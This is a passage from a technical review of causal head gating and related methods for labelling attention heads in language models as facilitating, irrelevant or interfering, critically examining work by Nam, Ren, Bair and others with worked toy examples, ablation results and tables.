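Suppose head X can do a job alone, heads Y and Z can do it only together, and performance drops slightly if all three are on. Under retention pressure, the best choice is to keep Y and Z and shut X, since that leaves two gates open instead of one. Under removal pressure, the best choice is to keep X and shut Y and Z. X then has a low retention gate and a high removal gate. Both values are correct given which other heads are on, because X does harm when Y and Z are on and is needed when they are off. Y and Z have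 high retention gates and low removal gates, so they are labelled irrelevant.

Nam and colleagues write that $G^+$ and $G^-$ diverge only rarely, "possibly reflecting richer head interactions". They presumably mean this reversed pattern, because they use the ordinary kind of divergence to identify irrelevant heads. One of their figures uses yellow for heads that score high on both facilitation and interference. But half of its panels take each head's highest scores over ten seeds, so a yellow head there may have been facilitating in one run and interfering in another without showing the reversed pattern in either.

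Researchers who need one label per head have to choose between the two roles. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues compare the averages of $1-G^+$ and $G^-$ and assign the role with the larger average. This makes the classification simple but hides the cases in which the background matters most.

### How λ decides what counts as irrelevant

"Mild pressure" is vague, and the size of λ affects the labels. An invented case with a single gate makes the effect easy to calculate. Suppose that the log-likelihood rises by $b\,G$ as the gate opens, where $b$ is constant, so that turning the head fully on is worth $b$. Under removal pressure, the downward push of size $|\lambda|$ and the upward push from the task balance when

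$$b\,G(1-G)=|\lambda|$$

Since $G(1-G)$ is never more than 1/4, the task can match the pressure only if $b$ is at least $4|\lambda|$. If $b$ is smaller, the gate falls whatever its starting value, until clipping ends the pressure at 0.018. If $b$ is larger, there are two points of balance:

$$G=\frac{1\pm\sqrt{1-4|\lambda|/b}}{2}$$

A gate that starts above the lower point settles at the upper one. A gate that starts below the lower point falls to the floor. With λ = −0.1, the cut-off is $b=0.4$:

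| Benefit $b$ | Removal gate $G^-$ | Starting gate needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.018 | none is high enough |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | above 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.89 | above 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.97 | above 0.03 |

A head worth 0.3 helps, but its removal gate falls to its minimum, so it is scored as irrelevant. At λ = −0.05, the cut-off would be 0.2 and the same head would be scored as facilitating. The upper balance point is always above 0.5, so a threshold of 0.5 separates the heads that withstood the pressure from the rest.

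Facilitation scores are a poor measure of how much a head helps, because they depend more on which side of the cut-off the head is on than on how far it is from the cut-off. Raising the benefit from 0.3 to 0.5 increases the score from 0.018 to 0.72, while raising it from 1 to 3 increases the score only from 0.89 to 0.97.

The last column shows that the first fit also raises the gates of helpful heads before the removal pressure begins. Without that fit, if a head worth 0.5 started with a gate of 0.2, its gate would fall to the minimum.

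Harmful heads behave the same way in reverse. Under retention pressure of the same size, the gate of a harmful head with an effect of size 1 settles at 0.11 if it starts below 0.89. With an effect of size 0.3, the gate rises to 0.982 and the head is classified as irrelevant. In this simple setting, $4|\lambda|$ therefore acts as the margin $\varepsilon$ in the definition of the roles, and any effect between −0.4 and +0.4 is treated as no effect.

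Two papers could report the same λ and set very different standards for irrelevance, because the effect of λ depends on how the loss is scaled. In Nam and colleagues' equation, both terms are sums. Doubling the number of examples doubles a head's total benefit but leaves the pressure on its gate unchanged, so the head needs only half the benefit per example to be kept. Ren and colleagues use a λ of magnitude 0.1 and average the log-likelihood over tokens and the penalty over heads. In a model with 672 heads, the pressure on each gate would then be 0.1/672, and the cut-off would be 0.4/672, or about 0.0006 per token. A head would be kept if it raised the probability of the right token by about 0.06% of its value, for example from 0.5000 to 0.5003.

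With many gates, the cut-off is less predictable. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues varied λ from half to twice their usual value in three models. As removal pressure increased, the number of components that survived rose from 4 to 6 in Gemma 12B, from 17 to 21 in Llama 8B and from 18 to 23 in Gemma 4B. With one gate, stronger pressure can only reduce the number of surviving heads. The components that changed status were borderline, having received their label in only about 60% of seeds on average.

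One possible explanation is that $b$ is not constant. When stronger pressure closes some gates, the model may rely more on the remaining components, which raises the benefit of keeping them. The researchers warn that the direction of a push doesn't determine where a gate will end up, because each component's contribution shifts as the other gates change. The rule of four times λ shows why there has to be a cut-off, but it can't be used to locate the cut-off in a real model.

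### Gate labels for the four-head example

The model with heads A, B, C and E shows what the method does when heads interact. It scores 10 points if A or B is on, loses 4 if E is on while C is off, and loses 1 if C is on. This example uses the score in place of the log-likelihood, sets the magnitude of λ to 0.05, and assumes that each fit finds the best setting available to it.

Every best-scoring setting leaves C and E off, so their gates stay shut in both fits. Retention pressure keeps A and B on, and removal pressure shuts one of them. With the gates rounded to 0 or 1, one seed might give:

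| Head | $G^+$ | $G^-$ | Label from the gates | Label in the intact model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | facilitating | irrelevant |
| B | 1 | 0 | irrelevant | irrelevant |
| C | 0 | 0 | interfering | facilitating |
| E | 0 | 0 | interfering | irrelevant |

Only B has the same label in both columns. A and B are identical, so small differences left over from the first fit determine which one survives removal, and another seed could swap their labels. The gates correctly show that the model depends on at least one of the pair and that E does harm, both of which single-head ablation misses. But a reader who saw only one run could not tell that B could replace A.

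The labels of C and E also depend on λ. At λ = 0.1, the retention fit would reach its lowest loss with all four heads on. Opening C and E together adds one point to the loss, but each logit rises by 8, from −4 to 4, so the penalty term lowers the loss by 16 × 0.1 = 1.6. C and E would then go the way the penalty term pushes them in both fits and be labelled irrelevant. A fit that started with both shut would probably miss this solution, because opening either one alone adds more to the loss than the 0.8 that the penalty term removes.

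Gradient descent can miss the best-scoring setting as well. From the intact model, no single switch brings an improvement, since the gain comes only when C and E are both off. Gates can move gradually, so it helps to extend the rules to intermediate values, for example with

$$P=10\,[1-(1-G_A)(1-G_B)]-4\,G_E(1-G_C)-G_C$$

The score then changes with C's gate at a rate of $4G_E-1$ and with E's gate at a rate of $-4(1-G_C)$. If both gates start at 0.9, the gradient that opens C's gate is more than six times as large as the one that closes E's. As C's gate approaches 1, the gradient on E's gate approaches 0, so plain gradient descent can take a very long time to close it. Adam may close it sooner because it enlarges the steps of gates with weak gradients.

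If the first fit stops on the plateau, the later fits start with C and E both on. Retention pressure keeps both on. Removal pressure turns off E, because nothing favors keeping it on, and then C, because C was only useful for cancelling E. Both heads are therefore classified as irrelevant, even though deleting C alone from the intact model would lower performance by 3 points.

The gates for A and B can also settle away from the best setting. Under removal pressure with λ = −0.05, two equal gates first settle at about 0.93, where the pushes on them balance. This balance is unstable, so a small difference between the gates slowly grows until one of them shuts. A short fit could end before then, with both heads labeled facilitating.

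## Do the gate scores predict what ablation does?

In the four-head model, the gates and single-head ablation agree on only one head. Nam and colleagues checked their scores on real models by switching heads on and off in score order and measuring the effect. They also compared the scores with causal mediation analysis, an older way of finding the heads that matter for a task.

### The ablation test

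Nam and colleagues tested four models from the Llama 3 family: Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.2-1B, and a version of the 3B model tuned to follow instructions. They fitted gates for each model on three tasks: mathematics problems with worked solutions (OpenMathInstruct2), questions about everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA), and the syntax part of BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. They used ten seeds for each of the twelve combinations of model and task, which gave 120 pairs of retention and removal gates.

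They then ranked the heads by facilitation, by irrelevance and by interference. Starting from the retention gates, they went down each ranking for up to 50 heads. At every step they compared the model with all the heads reached so far set to 1 and with the same heads set to 0. The ablation effect of that group of heads is the change in the target's log-probability when they go from 1 to 0. It was negative for the facilitation ranking, close to zero for the irrelevance ranking and positive for the interference ranking, at least until the interfering heads ran out.

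All three signs match the predictions. The facilitation result is the most convincing because the scores come from the removal gates, while the test uses the retention gates, which leave on more heads that could fill in for a missing one. A head needed in the first setting could easily be replaceable in the second. The irrelevance ranking also serves as a control. Removing the same number of heads by that ranking from the same gated model did almost no damage, so the damage from removing facilitating heads was not due only to how many were removed.

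Irrelevant heads have a near-zero effect partly because of how they were identified. The removal fit had already shut them all at once while optimizing for high log-likelihood, so one would expect the model to perform about as well without them.

The interference result also follows largely from how the gates were fitted. A retention gate stays shut only if opening it slightly would lower the log-likelihood enough to outweigh the pressure to open it. Nam and colleagues reopened these gates with the other retention gates in place and measured log-likelihood again. This confirms that the optimisation worked and that opening the gates fully also lowers the log-likelihood. It doesn't measure what the same heads do in the intact model, where all the other interfering heads are on.

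In the four-head model, the retention gates keep A and B on and C and E off. Testing one head at a time against that background gives:

| Head | Label from the gates | Effect with retention gates | Effect in the intact model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | facilitating | 0 | 0 |
| B | irrelevant | 0 | 0 |
| C | interfering | +1 | −3 |
| E | interfering | +4 | 0 |

A fails the test because B compensates for it. C and E pass, although removing either one from the intact model brings no gain. So a test of this kind can succeed even when the interference labels are wrong for the intact model, which is the one people actually use. In other settings, however, Han et al. (2025) report in *Heads up! Large Language Models Can Perform Tasks Without Your Instruction* that suppressing heads outside the group a task depends on can improve performance.

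The ablation test also measures the same quantity the gates were trained to improve, the log-probability of the target text. When the target is a one-word answer, a higher log-probability at least brings the model closer to answering correctly. But a worked solution in mathematics is one particular text, and a head can raise its log-probability by predicting the wording or the LaTeX formatting. Removing that head would not necessarily lead to more wrong answers.

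In describing the test, Nam and colleagues don't say whether they used new prompts or the ones they had fitted the gates on. An example for the code package on PyPI loads 50,000 mathematics problems for training and 5,000 for validation, but nothing shows that the ablation test used that split. If they fitted at most 1,024 gates on 50,000 problems, overfitting would be unlikely to explain the mathematics result, but it is a more serious concern with smaller datasets.

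A stricter test would remove single heads from the intact model on new prompts and measure accuracy as well as log-probability. Nam and colleagues partly do this with contrastive gating, fitting gates on five word tasks and measuring accuracy on a sixth.

### How many heads have each role

Counting every head that scores at least 0.5, Nam and colleagues found similar shares for syntax and commonsense questions and a very different picture for mathematics:

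| Task | Facilitating | Irrelevant | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 25.6% | 63.0% | 11.4% |
| Commonsense | 27.4% | 64.6% | 8.0% |
| Mathematics | 52.6% | 39.0% | 8.4% |

The last column is the remainder after subtracting the other two, and contains the heads that are only interfering and those whose gates ended too near the middle to reach 0.5 on any score. Many heads change roles from one seed to the next, so the table describes the make-up of a typical fit, not fixed groups of heads.

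Nam and colleagues think mathematics needs more heads because it is more complex and involves several steps of reasoning. They also point out that a worked solution requires several abilities at once, including reading English and writing LaTeX. This is a slightly different explanation, since a long but easy text might also need many heads if it required several abilities.

Target length could also matter because the published loss sums over tokens. Like extra examples, extra tokens raise a head's total benefit but not the pressure on its gate. A head that adds 0.01 to the log-likelihood of every token adds 0.01 in total on a one-token answer and 2 on a 200-token solution. With equal numbers of examples and the same λ, the head could be irrelevant for commonsense questions and facilitating for mathematics even if it contributes the same amount per token. How much of the gap this explains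 depends on whether the fitting code sums over tokens, as the equation does, or averages over them. Repeating the mathematics fit with a loss averaged over tokens would help to settle this.

The shares vary much less between models than between tasks. Nam and colleagues correlated head scores for all six pairs of the four models, on each of the three tasks and for each of the three scores. The lowest of these 54 correlations was 0.949 and the average was 0.992.

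It is unclear what these correlations compare, because a correlation needs paired values and the models have different numbers of heads (512 in the 1B model, 672 in each 3B model and 1,024 in the 8B model). Only the two 3B models have heads that match one to one. Even for those two, a correlation of 0.99 between individual heads would be surprising, because the same head often changes roles between seeds of a single model. Nam and colleagues probably correlated some summary of each model's scores, since they discuss the correlations as evidence about how the scores are distributed.

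The meaning of the reported correlations depends on how they were computed. Suppose that every score is 0 or 1, and that we sort each model's heads by score and correlate the two sorted lists. If 25% of heads score 1 in one model and 50% in the other, the correlation is 0.58. With 25% and 27%, it is 0.95. If the reported correlations were computed this way, they would mean that the shares are nearly the same. Another method is to correlate the cumulative curves, which give the percentage of heads below each threshold. If one curve rises from 70% to 75% and the other from 45% to 50% in the same steps, the correlation is exactly 1 even though the shares differ by 25 points.

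Either way, the result is about how many heads have each role, not which heads they are. The four models are also closely related. According to Nam and colleagues, the 1B model was distilled from the 8B model (trained to imitate its outputs), and the 3B model was distilled from a larger Llama. The agreement may therefore not extend to models with a different design or training history.

### The comparison with causal mediation analysis

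Causal mediation analysis measures how much of the effect of a change in the prompt passes through a particular component. It is a form of patching with matched prompts, in which researchers copy one head's output from the run on one prompt into the run on the other and measure how much the answer changes. Nam and colleagues applied it to the instruction-tuned 3B model in two settings from earlier studies.

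The first setting comes from Todd and colleagues' work on function vectors, which are internal vectors that represent the task a prompt's examples illustrate. It has six tasks: antonyms, capitalisation, capitals of countries, English to French, present to past tense, and singular to plural. Each prompt has ten worked examples followed by a question. To corrupt a prompt, the experimenter shuffles the answers among the examples so that the model can no longer tell what the task is. For example, "hot – cold, tall – short" might become "hot – short, tall – cold". A head's indirect effect is how much the right answer recovers when the experimenter restores that head's output from the uncorrupted run. The head's mediation score is the average of this effect over prompts.

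The second setting uses abstract rules. In an ABA pattern the third item repeats the first, as in "flow, Started, flow", and in an ABB pattern it repeats the second. Yang and colleagues, some of whom also worked on causal head gating, earlier described three kinds of heads that carry out the task in stages. Abstraction heads represent an item by its place in the pattern (A or B), induction heads predict which of the two symbols comes next, and retrieval heads look up the actual word. To find these heads, the experimenter pairs prompts that give the same word a different symbol, or that swap the words but keep the rule. If copying a head's output from one prompt to the other shifts the answer as its proposed function predicts, the head counts as mediating.

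Mediating heads had higher facilitation scores than the other heads in both settings. For the function-vector tasks, where "mediating" meant a score more than three standard deviations above the mean, the difference gave t = 8.52. For the ABA and ABB rules, where it meant a statistically significant score, t was 11.18. A t-value is the difference between two group averages divided by its standard error, so differences with t-values this large are very unlikely to be due to chance. The t-values don't measure the size of the differences in points of facilitation.

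Nam and colleagues report 23.05 and 53.77 degrees of freedom, which give a clue to the number of heads involved. The values are fractional, so the test was probably Welch's t-test, which allows the groups to have unequal variances. In that test, the degrees of freedom are at least the size of the smaller group minus one. The smaller group, presumably the mediating heads, therefore had at most 24 heads in the first comparison and 54 in the second.

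This is more independent evidence than the ablation test, because the mediation scores are computed without the gates and come from replacing a head's output with its output on another prompt instead of scaling it towards zero. However, the comparison covers only facilitation and doesn't test the interference scores. It also doesn't require every facilitating head to be a mediating one. Like any denoising of single heads, it misses heads that work only in combination. In the function-vector prompts, the question at the end is the same in both versions, so a head that only reads the question may be essential and still have a mediation score near zero.

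The facilitation scores in this comparison are each head's maximum over several runs, so they aren't typical scores either. Nam and colleagues fitted ten sets of gates per function-vector task and twenty for the ABA and ABB rules. Taking the maximum is reasonable because, if several circuits can do the task, a head that belongs to one of them will look irrelevant whenever the fit settles on another. But a high maximum shows only that a head was needed in at least one run, not that it is usually needed. If runs are independent, a head that is facilitating in 20% of them has an 89% chance of scoring 0.5 or more at least once in ten runs, and a 99% chance in twenty. Even a head that is facilitating in only 5% of runs has a 64% chance in twenty.

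Taking the maximum can stretch or shrink the difference between groups. Heads that are facilitating in 1% and 20% of runs would have a 10% and an 89% chance of passing the threshold at least once in ten runs, so a modest gap becomes a large one. For heads at 20% and 90%, the gap shrinks from 70 percentage points to about 11. The t-values might therefore be very different for average scores. The comparison does support the claim that mediating heads tend to belong to at least one of the circuits that gating finds.

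### CoCHI: using the scores to correct overconfidence

Ren and colleagues use the scores in a method called CoCHI (Class-oriented Causal Head Intervention), which switches off heads to improve calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, so a perfect score is 0.

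The method sorts a model's answers to four-option questions into four classes, by whether the answer is right and whether the model's confidence is at least 0.5. It then fits gates for each class separately, using the model's own answers as the targets. So for the confident wrong answers, a "facilitating" head is one that helps the model give the same wrong answer again.

Ren and colleagues give each head a "necessary" score and a "sufficient" score, both of which are gate values. A head is facilitating if both are at least 0.5 and interfering if only the sufficient score is. All other heads are irrelevant. To translate these labels into those of Nam and colleagues, one has to know which score is the removal gate, and the paper contradicts itself on this point. According to the text, a λ of +0.1 pushes gates towards 0 and yields the necessary score. In the printed loss, as in Nam and colleagues'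 equation, a positive λ pushes them towards 1. The labels come out differently depending on which is right:

| $G^+$ | $G^-$ | Nam and colleagues | Ren and colleagues, going by the text | Ren and colleagues, going by the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | facilitating | facilitating | facilitating |
| low | low | interfering | irrelevant | irrelevant |
| high | low | irrelevant | interfering | irrelevant |
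| low | high | facilitating and interfering | irrelevant | interfering |

On both readings, Ren and colleagues label Nam and colleagues' harmful heads irrelevant, and the heads they call interfering are either Nam and colleagues' irrelevant heads or heads with the rare reversed pattern. The text is probably the better guide to what they ran, since it matches the package on PyPI on both λ and the roles, although Ren and colleagues don't mention the package. The swap doesn't look deliberate, because their background section correctly describes interfering heads as those whose gates stay low even under pressure to open.

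The mislabelling affects how to read their ablation results. They switched off groups of heads, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B, and tested accuracy on MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions in 57 subjects.

| Heads switched off | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitating for confident wrong answers | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| Not facilitating for confident right answers | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| "Interfering" for confident right answers | 0.43 | 0.07 |
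| Both of the first two groups | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Random heads | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| CoCHI's final selection | 0.61 | 0.05 |

With no heads switched off, accuracy is about 0.60, compared with 0.25 for guessing. The 0.60 figure comes from temperature scaling, a standard calibration method. It divides all of a model's logits by the same number, so it never changes the model's top answer.

Removing the "interfering" heads lowered accuracy from about 0.60 to 0.43, whereas it should have raised accuracy if those heads really hindered right answers. They are more likely the heads that Nam and colleagues would call irrelevant. But causal head gating predicts that removing irrelevant heads won't change accuracy, so the 17-point drop contradicts that prediction too.

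The way Ren and colleagues fitted the gates plausibly explains this. They used at most ten examples per class, and the target for each example was a single letter. For Llama-3.1-8B, they were therefore setting 1,024 gates to reproduce at most ten letters. Many different settings could do this equally well, and a head that has little effect on ten questions may be important on thousands of others. The ablation also left on the heads that both fits had shut off, so the other active heads were not the same as when the "interfering" heads had proved dispensable. The results don't include the number of heads in each group, so readers can't tell whether 17 points is a large loss for the number removed.

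The first row of the table is a reason to be cautious about the word "responsible", which Ren and colleagues use for heads that facilitate confident mistakes. Removing these heads left the model with fewer right answers than guessing would produce. The model has to read the question, compare the options and output a letter whether its answer is right or wrong, so most of these heads may be heads for answering multiple-choice questions.

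CoCHI's final selection is much smaller. The method pools the first two groups in the table, ranks the heads by the larger of their two scores, and switches off only the top ten in Llama-3.1-8B and the top eight in each of Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. Ren and colleagues chose each number by trying every value from 1 to 20 and taking the one with the lowest ECE, provided that accuracy fell by no more than 1%.

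Ranking by the larger score gives an odd order for heads P, Q and R, the invented examples of the three roles. They would score 0.98, 0.04 and 0.97, so P, which is facilitating, and R, which is irrelevant, are practically tied, while Q, the only harmful one, comes last. A head that hinders confident right answers can therefore reach the final selection only if it also scored high for the confident wrong ones. If roles are distributed roughly as in Nam and colleagues' experiments, about nine heads in ten have at least one high gate, so which of them make the top ten depends on tiny differences.

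The method nevertheless had the lowest ECE of five calibration methods with all three models on MMLU, the medical benchmark MedMCQA and the science test SciQ. Its ECE was between 0.0004 and 0.022 lower than that of the next-best method. Accuracy mostly stayed the same or rose slightly, though with Llama-3.1-8B on OpenBookQA, another science test, it was 1.3 points lower than with temperature scaling.

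Some of that lead depends on the confidence threshold that separates the classes. Ren and colleagues tried six thresholds on MMLU, and ECE ranged from 0.049 to 0.071. Temperature scaling achieved 0.057 with Llama-3.1-8B, and only two thresholds, 0.2 and 0.5, gave a lower ECE. The main results use 0.5, the best of the six.

On MMLU, ECE also fell more for right answers with low confidence (by 0.10) than for the confident wrong answers that CoCHI is meant to correct. If the groups were based on the unmasked model's answers, almost any mild disturbance could have lowered ECE in both, because answers picked for unusually high or low confidence tend to move back towards average confidence when the model changes.

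The improvement in calibration could come from the heads' roles, from the search for the best number of heads, or from a slight weakening of the model that lowers its confidence. A search over random selections of one to twenty heads, with the same rule for choosing the number, would separate these explanations. The random heads in the table don't provide that control. Ren and colleagues describe them as matched in size, but switching off ten random heads out of 1,024 would hardly reduce accuracy to 0.21, so they were probably matched to one of the larger groups.

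## Facilitating heads: needed, sufficient or specific to the task

Ren and colleagues call a facilitating head "both necessary and sufficient" for a behaviour. They say their sufficient score measures how well a head reproduces the behaviour alone, but their fitting procedure never runs a head alone. Readers can also easily mistake "facilitating for arithmetic" for "specialised in arithmetic". Bair and colleagues provide better evidence on these points, because they removed small groups of heads from otherwise intact models and tested the models on several tasks.

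### Finding heads by random removal

In each run, Bair and colleagues zero a random set of heads and measure accuracy on a sample of questions (100 for maths and code). For $M$ runs and $N$ heads, they then solve

$$\hat x=\arg\min_x\;\frac{1}{2M}\,\lVert y-(\beta_0+\Phi x)\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert x\rVert_1$$

Here $y$ lists the $M$ accuracies. $\Phi$ is a table with a row for each run and a column for each head, and it has a 1 wherever the head was off. $\beta_0$ is the accuracy with every head on, and $x_j$ is the ablation effect of head $j$. The last term is the Lasso penalty, which adds up the absolute sizes of the effects and so pushes small ones to exactly zero. (This λ is unrelated to the pressure on gates.) The heads with the most negative coefficients are the candidates.

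Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so 100 runs can't determine all the effects without further assumptions. Bair and colleagues assume sparsity, meaning that only a few heads matter much for a given task, and additivity, meaning that the effect of removing several heads is roughly the sum of their separate effects. The regression treats any interaction between heads as noise. Under these assumptions, results from compressed sensing, a field of signal processing, imply that the number of runs needed grows with $k\log(N/k)$, where $N$ is the total number of heads and $k$ is the number that matter. For five heads out of 1,024, that expression is about 27, and the number of runs needed is this value times an unknown constant.

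For maths in Llama-3.1-8B, each of the 100 runs switched off 2% of the heads (about 20), so each head was off in only about two runs. Bair and colleagues balance the sets so that every head is switched off about equally often. With independent random draws, about 13% of the heads would never be switched off. Two noisy measurements can reveal a head whose removal lowers accuracy by 28 points, but are unlikely to reveal one whose removal lowers it by two.

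They also can't reveal most backups. Any pair of heads has only about a 4% chance of being off together even once in the 100 runs. So heads like A and B in the four-head model, where either is enough, would both get coefficients near zero, just as in single-head ablation. Removing more heads per run would turn off more of these pairs together, but the added damage to the model would make the effects of single heads harder to see.

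The regression's main advantage is that it needs few evaluations. It found five heads with 100 evaluations, and removing them lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by 48.4 points. A greedy search, which removes each head in turn, keeps the most damaging removal and starts again, takes 5,120 evaluations to find five heads, and removing those lowered accuracy by 55.4 points. Testing each head once takes 1,024 evaluations and did about as well as the regression (47.9 points).

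These counts leave out the search for good settings. Bair and colleagues recommend trying 100, 200 and 300 runs at each of three removal rates, a total of 1,800 evaluations if every combination uses new runs. On a new task, the regression could therefore take more evaluations than testing every head once.

### How much depends on five heads

The effects of removing the five chosen heads were often large. These are averages over three seeds, in per cent and percentage points:

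| Model | Task | Intact model | Five heads removed | Change on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K (maths) | 78.5 | 37.8 | −1.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | GSM8K (maths) | 82.6 | 22.1 | −1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MBPP (code) | 58.4 | 46.7 | −0.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | MBPP (code) | 36.0 | 0.0 | −2.2 |

Removing five random heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its GSM8K score by only about 6 points. Zero ablation of the chosen heads lowered it by 40.6 points and mean ablation by 36.3, so the result doesn't depend much on the use of zero ablation.

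Bair and colleagues call such heads necessary, which strictly means that removing them eliminates the behaviour. This is true of the code heads in Qwen-2.5-14B but not of the maths heads in Llama-3.1-8B, because that model still solved more than a third of the problems without them. The term "facilitating" is accurate for both sets of heads.

Some of the five heads in a group may do little for the task. In Llama-3.1-8B, two heads account for a 35-point loss on GSM8K. Bair and colleagues compared the regression's top five heads with the top five from testing each head once. On average, only a third matched, rising to just over half with 300 runs. They chose five partly to leave room for such errors.

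### Why keeping only those heads fails

Bair and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that the task-specific heads are not sufficient, but they give no figures. One would expect this result from their other findings, because they had deliberately excluded some of the heads that maths needs most.

These are the universal heads, which the regression sometimes returns along with the task-specific ones. Most are in the first two layers. The table shows what happens when one of them is missing from Llama-3.1-8B (L1H29 is head 29 in layer 1, counting from 0):

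| Head removed | GSM8K | HumanEval (code) | HellaSwag (everyday situations) | MMLU | Rhyming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (accuracy) | 78.5 | 68.3 | 79.3 | 68.0 | 65.5 |
| L1H29 | −77.3 | −68.3 | −49.3 | −44.8 | +0.8 |
| L1H31 | −77.2 | −68.3 | −47.8 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| L0H31 | −9.1 | −68.3 | −32.4 | −4.4 | −0.9 |

Removing L1H29 alone reduces maths performance more than removing all five maths heads. Without it, the model often repeats one sentence of its reasoning on GSM8K, and on MBPP it writes a function that tests for prime numbers whatever the question asks. A model that kept the five maths heads but lost L1H29 would be unlikely to solve a problem.

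A sufficient set is much larger because it has to include this kind of general machinery. Removal pressure leaves one such set. In the fits by Nam and colleagues, for syntax it contained about a quarter of all heads, and for mathematics about half. A head in the set need not do anything useful on its own.

### Specific compared with what?

The universal heads L1H29 and L1H31 would rank far above the maths heads by their effect on GSM8K. Bair and colleagues point out that the heads their method finds usually affect only one task, even though it doesn't search for such heads. But they removed the universal heads from their lists before reporting this, so part of the specificity comes from that step.

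The choice of comparison tasks matters just as much. Removing L1H31 cuts the GSM8K score by 77.2 points and the MMLU score by 0.2, so on these two tests alone the head would look almost perfectly specific to maths. Results on HellaSwag and HumanEval show that it isn't. Whether a head counts as "universal" also depends on the tasks compared, as the rhyming scores in the table show.

The general tests in the five-head experiments are four multiple-choice benchmarks, whereas both code tests require the model to write programs. A head that the model needs for writing any long answer could therefore be mistaken for a code head. The maths result is more secure, because disabling the heads found with GSM8K also cut accuracy by 60.2 points on a separate multiple-choice arithmetic test.

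Sometimes a test's format, rather than its subject, determines which heads matter. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing head L0H14 lowers MMLU accuracy from 60.4% to about chance (23.7%) and does similar damage on WMDP, which tests hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. GSM8K accuracy falls by only 1.3 points. Bair and colleagues call L0H14 a "knowledge-based multiple-choice" head. Yet accuracy rises by 0.4 points on ARC-Challenge, which also consists of multiple-choice science questions, possibly because standard evaluation code compares answer letters on MMLU and WMDP but the full text of the answers on ARC. The head may be needed for matching an answer to its letter.

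The role of a group of heads can also differ between tests of the same subject. *Thinking Sparks!* reports that halving the output of one group in a small maths model lowered the model's score on the AIME 2024 competition from 13.3% to 3.3%, but raised its scores on two other maths benchmarks, from 56% to 63% and from 38.5% to 42.1%. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the model went from four right answers to one. Still, if these differences are real, the same heads are facilitating for one maths test and interfering for two others.

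### Contrastive gating

Comparing tasks after the gates are fitted shows whether a head is specific to one task, while contrastive gating makes the comparison part of the fitting. Nam and colleagues developed it because a task usually has several parts. For example, to give the opposite of a word after seeing ten worked examples, a model has to infer from the examples that the task is antonyms and then produce the antonym. Ordinary gating finds heads for both parts but doesn't show which heads serve which part.

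They therefore write the same task in two formats. One gives ten worked examples, and the other gives a description of the task and a single example. They then fit one set of gates to keep performance on one format, $\mathcal D_R$, and destroy it on the other, $\mathcal D_F$:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{contrastive}}(G)=\mathcal L(G;\mathcal D_R,\lambda)-\mathcal L(G;\mathcal D_F,\lambda)$$

Nam and colleagues specify a negative λ, which should push gates towards 0. As printed, though, the two losses contain the same penalty on the same gates, so the subtraction cancels it and leaves

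$$-\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal D_R}\log P(y\mid x;G)\;+\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal D_F}\log P(y\mid x;G)$$

Presumably their code applies the pressure only once, since otherwise λ would do nothing.

The two remaining terms can change the loss by different amounts. Raising the probability of an answer in the retained format from 0.5 to 1 lowers the loss by 0.69. Cutting the probability of an answer in the other format from 0.001 to 0.0001 lowers it by 2.3, even though the model had already stopped giving that answer. Training can therefore reduce the loss more by further damaging one format than by protecting the other.

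The experiment used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and the six word tasks from the comparison with causal mediation analysis. Nam and colleagues fitted the gates on five tasks and tested them on the sixth, so the gates could not succeed just by blocking particular answers they had been fitted on. They repeated this for each task and in both directions. When singular-to-plural was the held-out task, accuracy was:

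| Gates fitted to keep | Ten examples | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| no gates applied | 98% | 98% |
| learning from examples | 92% | 0% |
| following instructions | 0% | 21% |

The first set of gates separates the formats almost perfectly. The second destroys learning from examples, but it also lowers performance from 98% to 21% on the ability it was supposed to preserve. Nam and colleagues call this drop more modest, which is true only compared with a drop to zero.

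Across the six tasks, performance collapsed on the format that the gates were fitted to disrupt. Performance on the format they were fitted to retain held up on four tasks when that format was examples and on three when it was instructions. It held up in both cases only for English-to-French and present-to-past, and in neither case for antonyms.

### What the separation shows about a head's purpose

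The successful cases narrow down why some heads are facilitating. If the model can still turn singulars into plurals from examples without a group of heads, those heads can't be essential for forming plurals. They must help with something that only the instruction version requires, such as reading the description. An ordinary facilitation score doesn't support this inference.

Nam and colleagues suggest that the failures occur because heads that carry out a task overlap with heads that identify the task. The failures could also result from the held-out design, because removal pressure shuts off heads that none of the five fitted tasks needs, and these may include heads that only the sixth task needs. Antonyms could then fail in both directions even if the two formats used entirely separate heads. Checking whether the retained format also failed on the five fitted tasks would help decide between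 the two explanations.

The prompts with ten examples are also longer than those with one example and a sentence of description, so some of the separation could come from heads that handle long or repetitive prompts. Padding the instruction prompts to the same length would test this. The instruction prompts also contain an example, so the experiment doesn't completely isolate instruction-following.

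Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, avoid that last problem by using instructions with no examples. They scored heads on about 50 word tasks with the function-vector form of causal mediation analysis, then took the 20 highest-scoring heads for each prompt format, instructions and examples. The two lists shared 7 heads in both versions of Llama-3.2-3B that they tested and 4 in both versions of Llama-3.1-8B. This is more than chance would produce, since two random lists of 20 would share fewer than one head on average, but most of the heads on the two lists differ.

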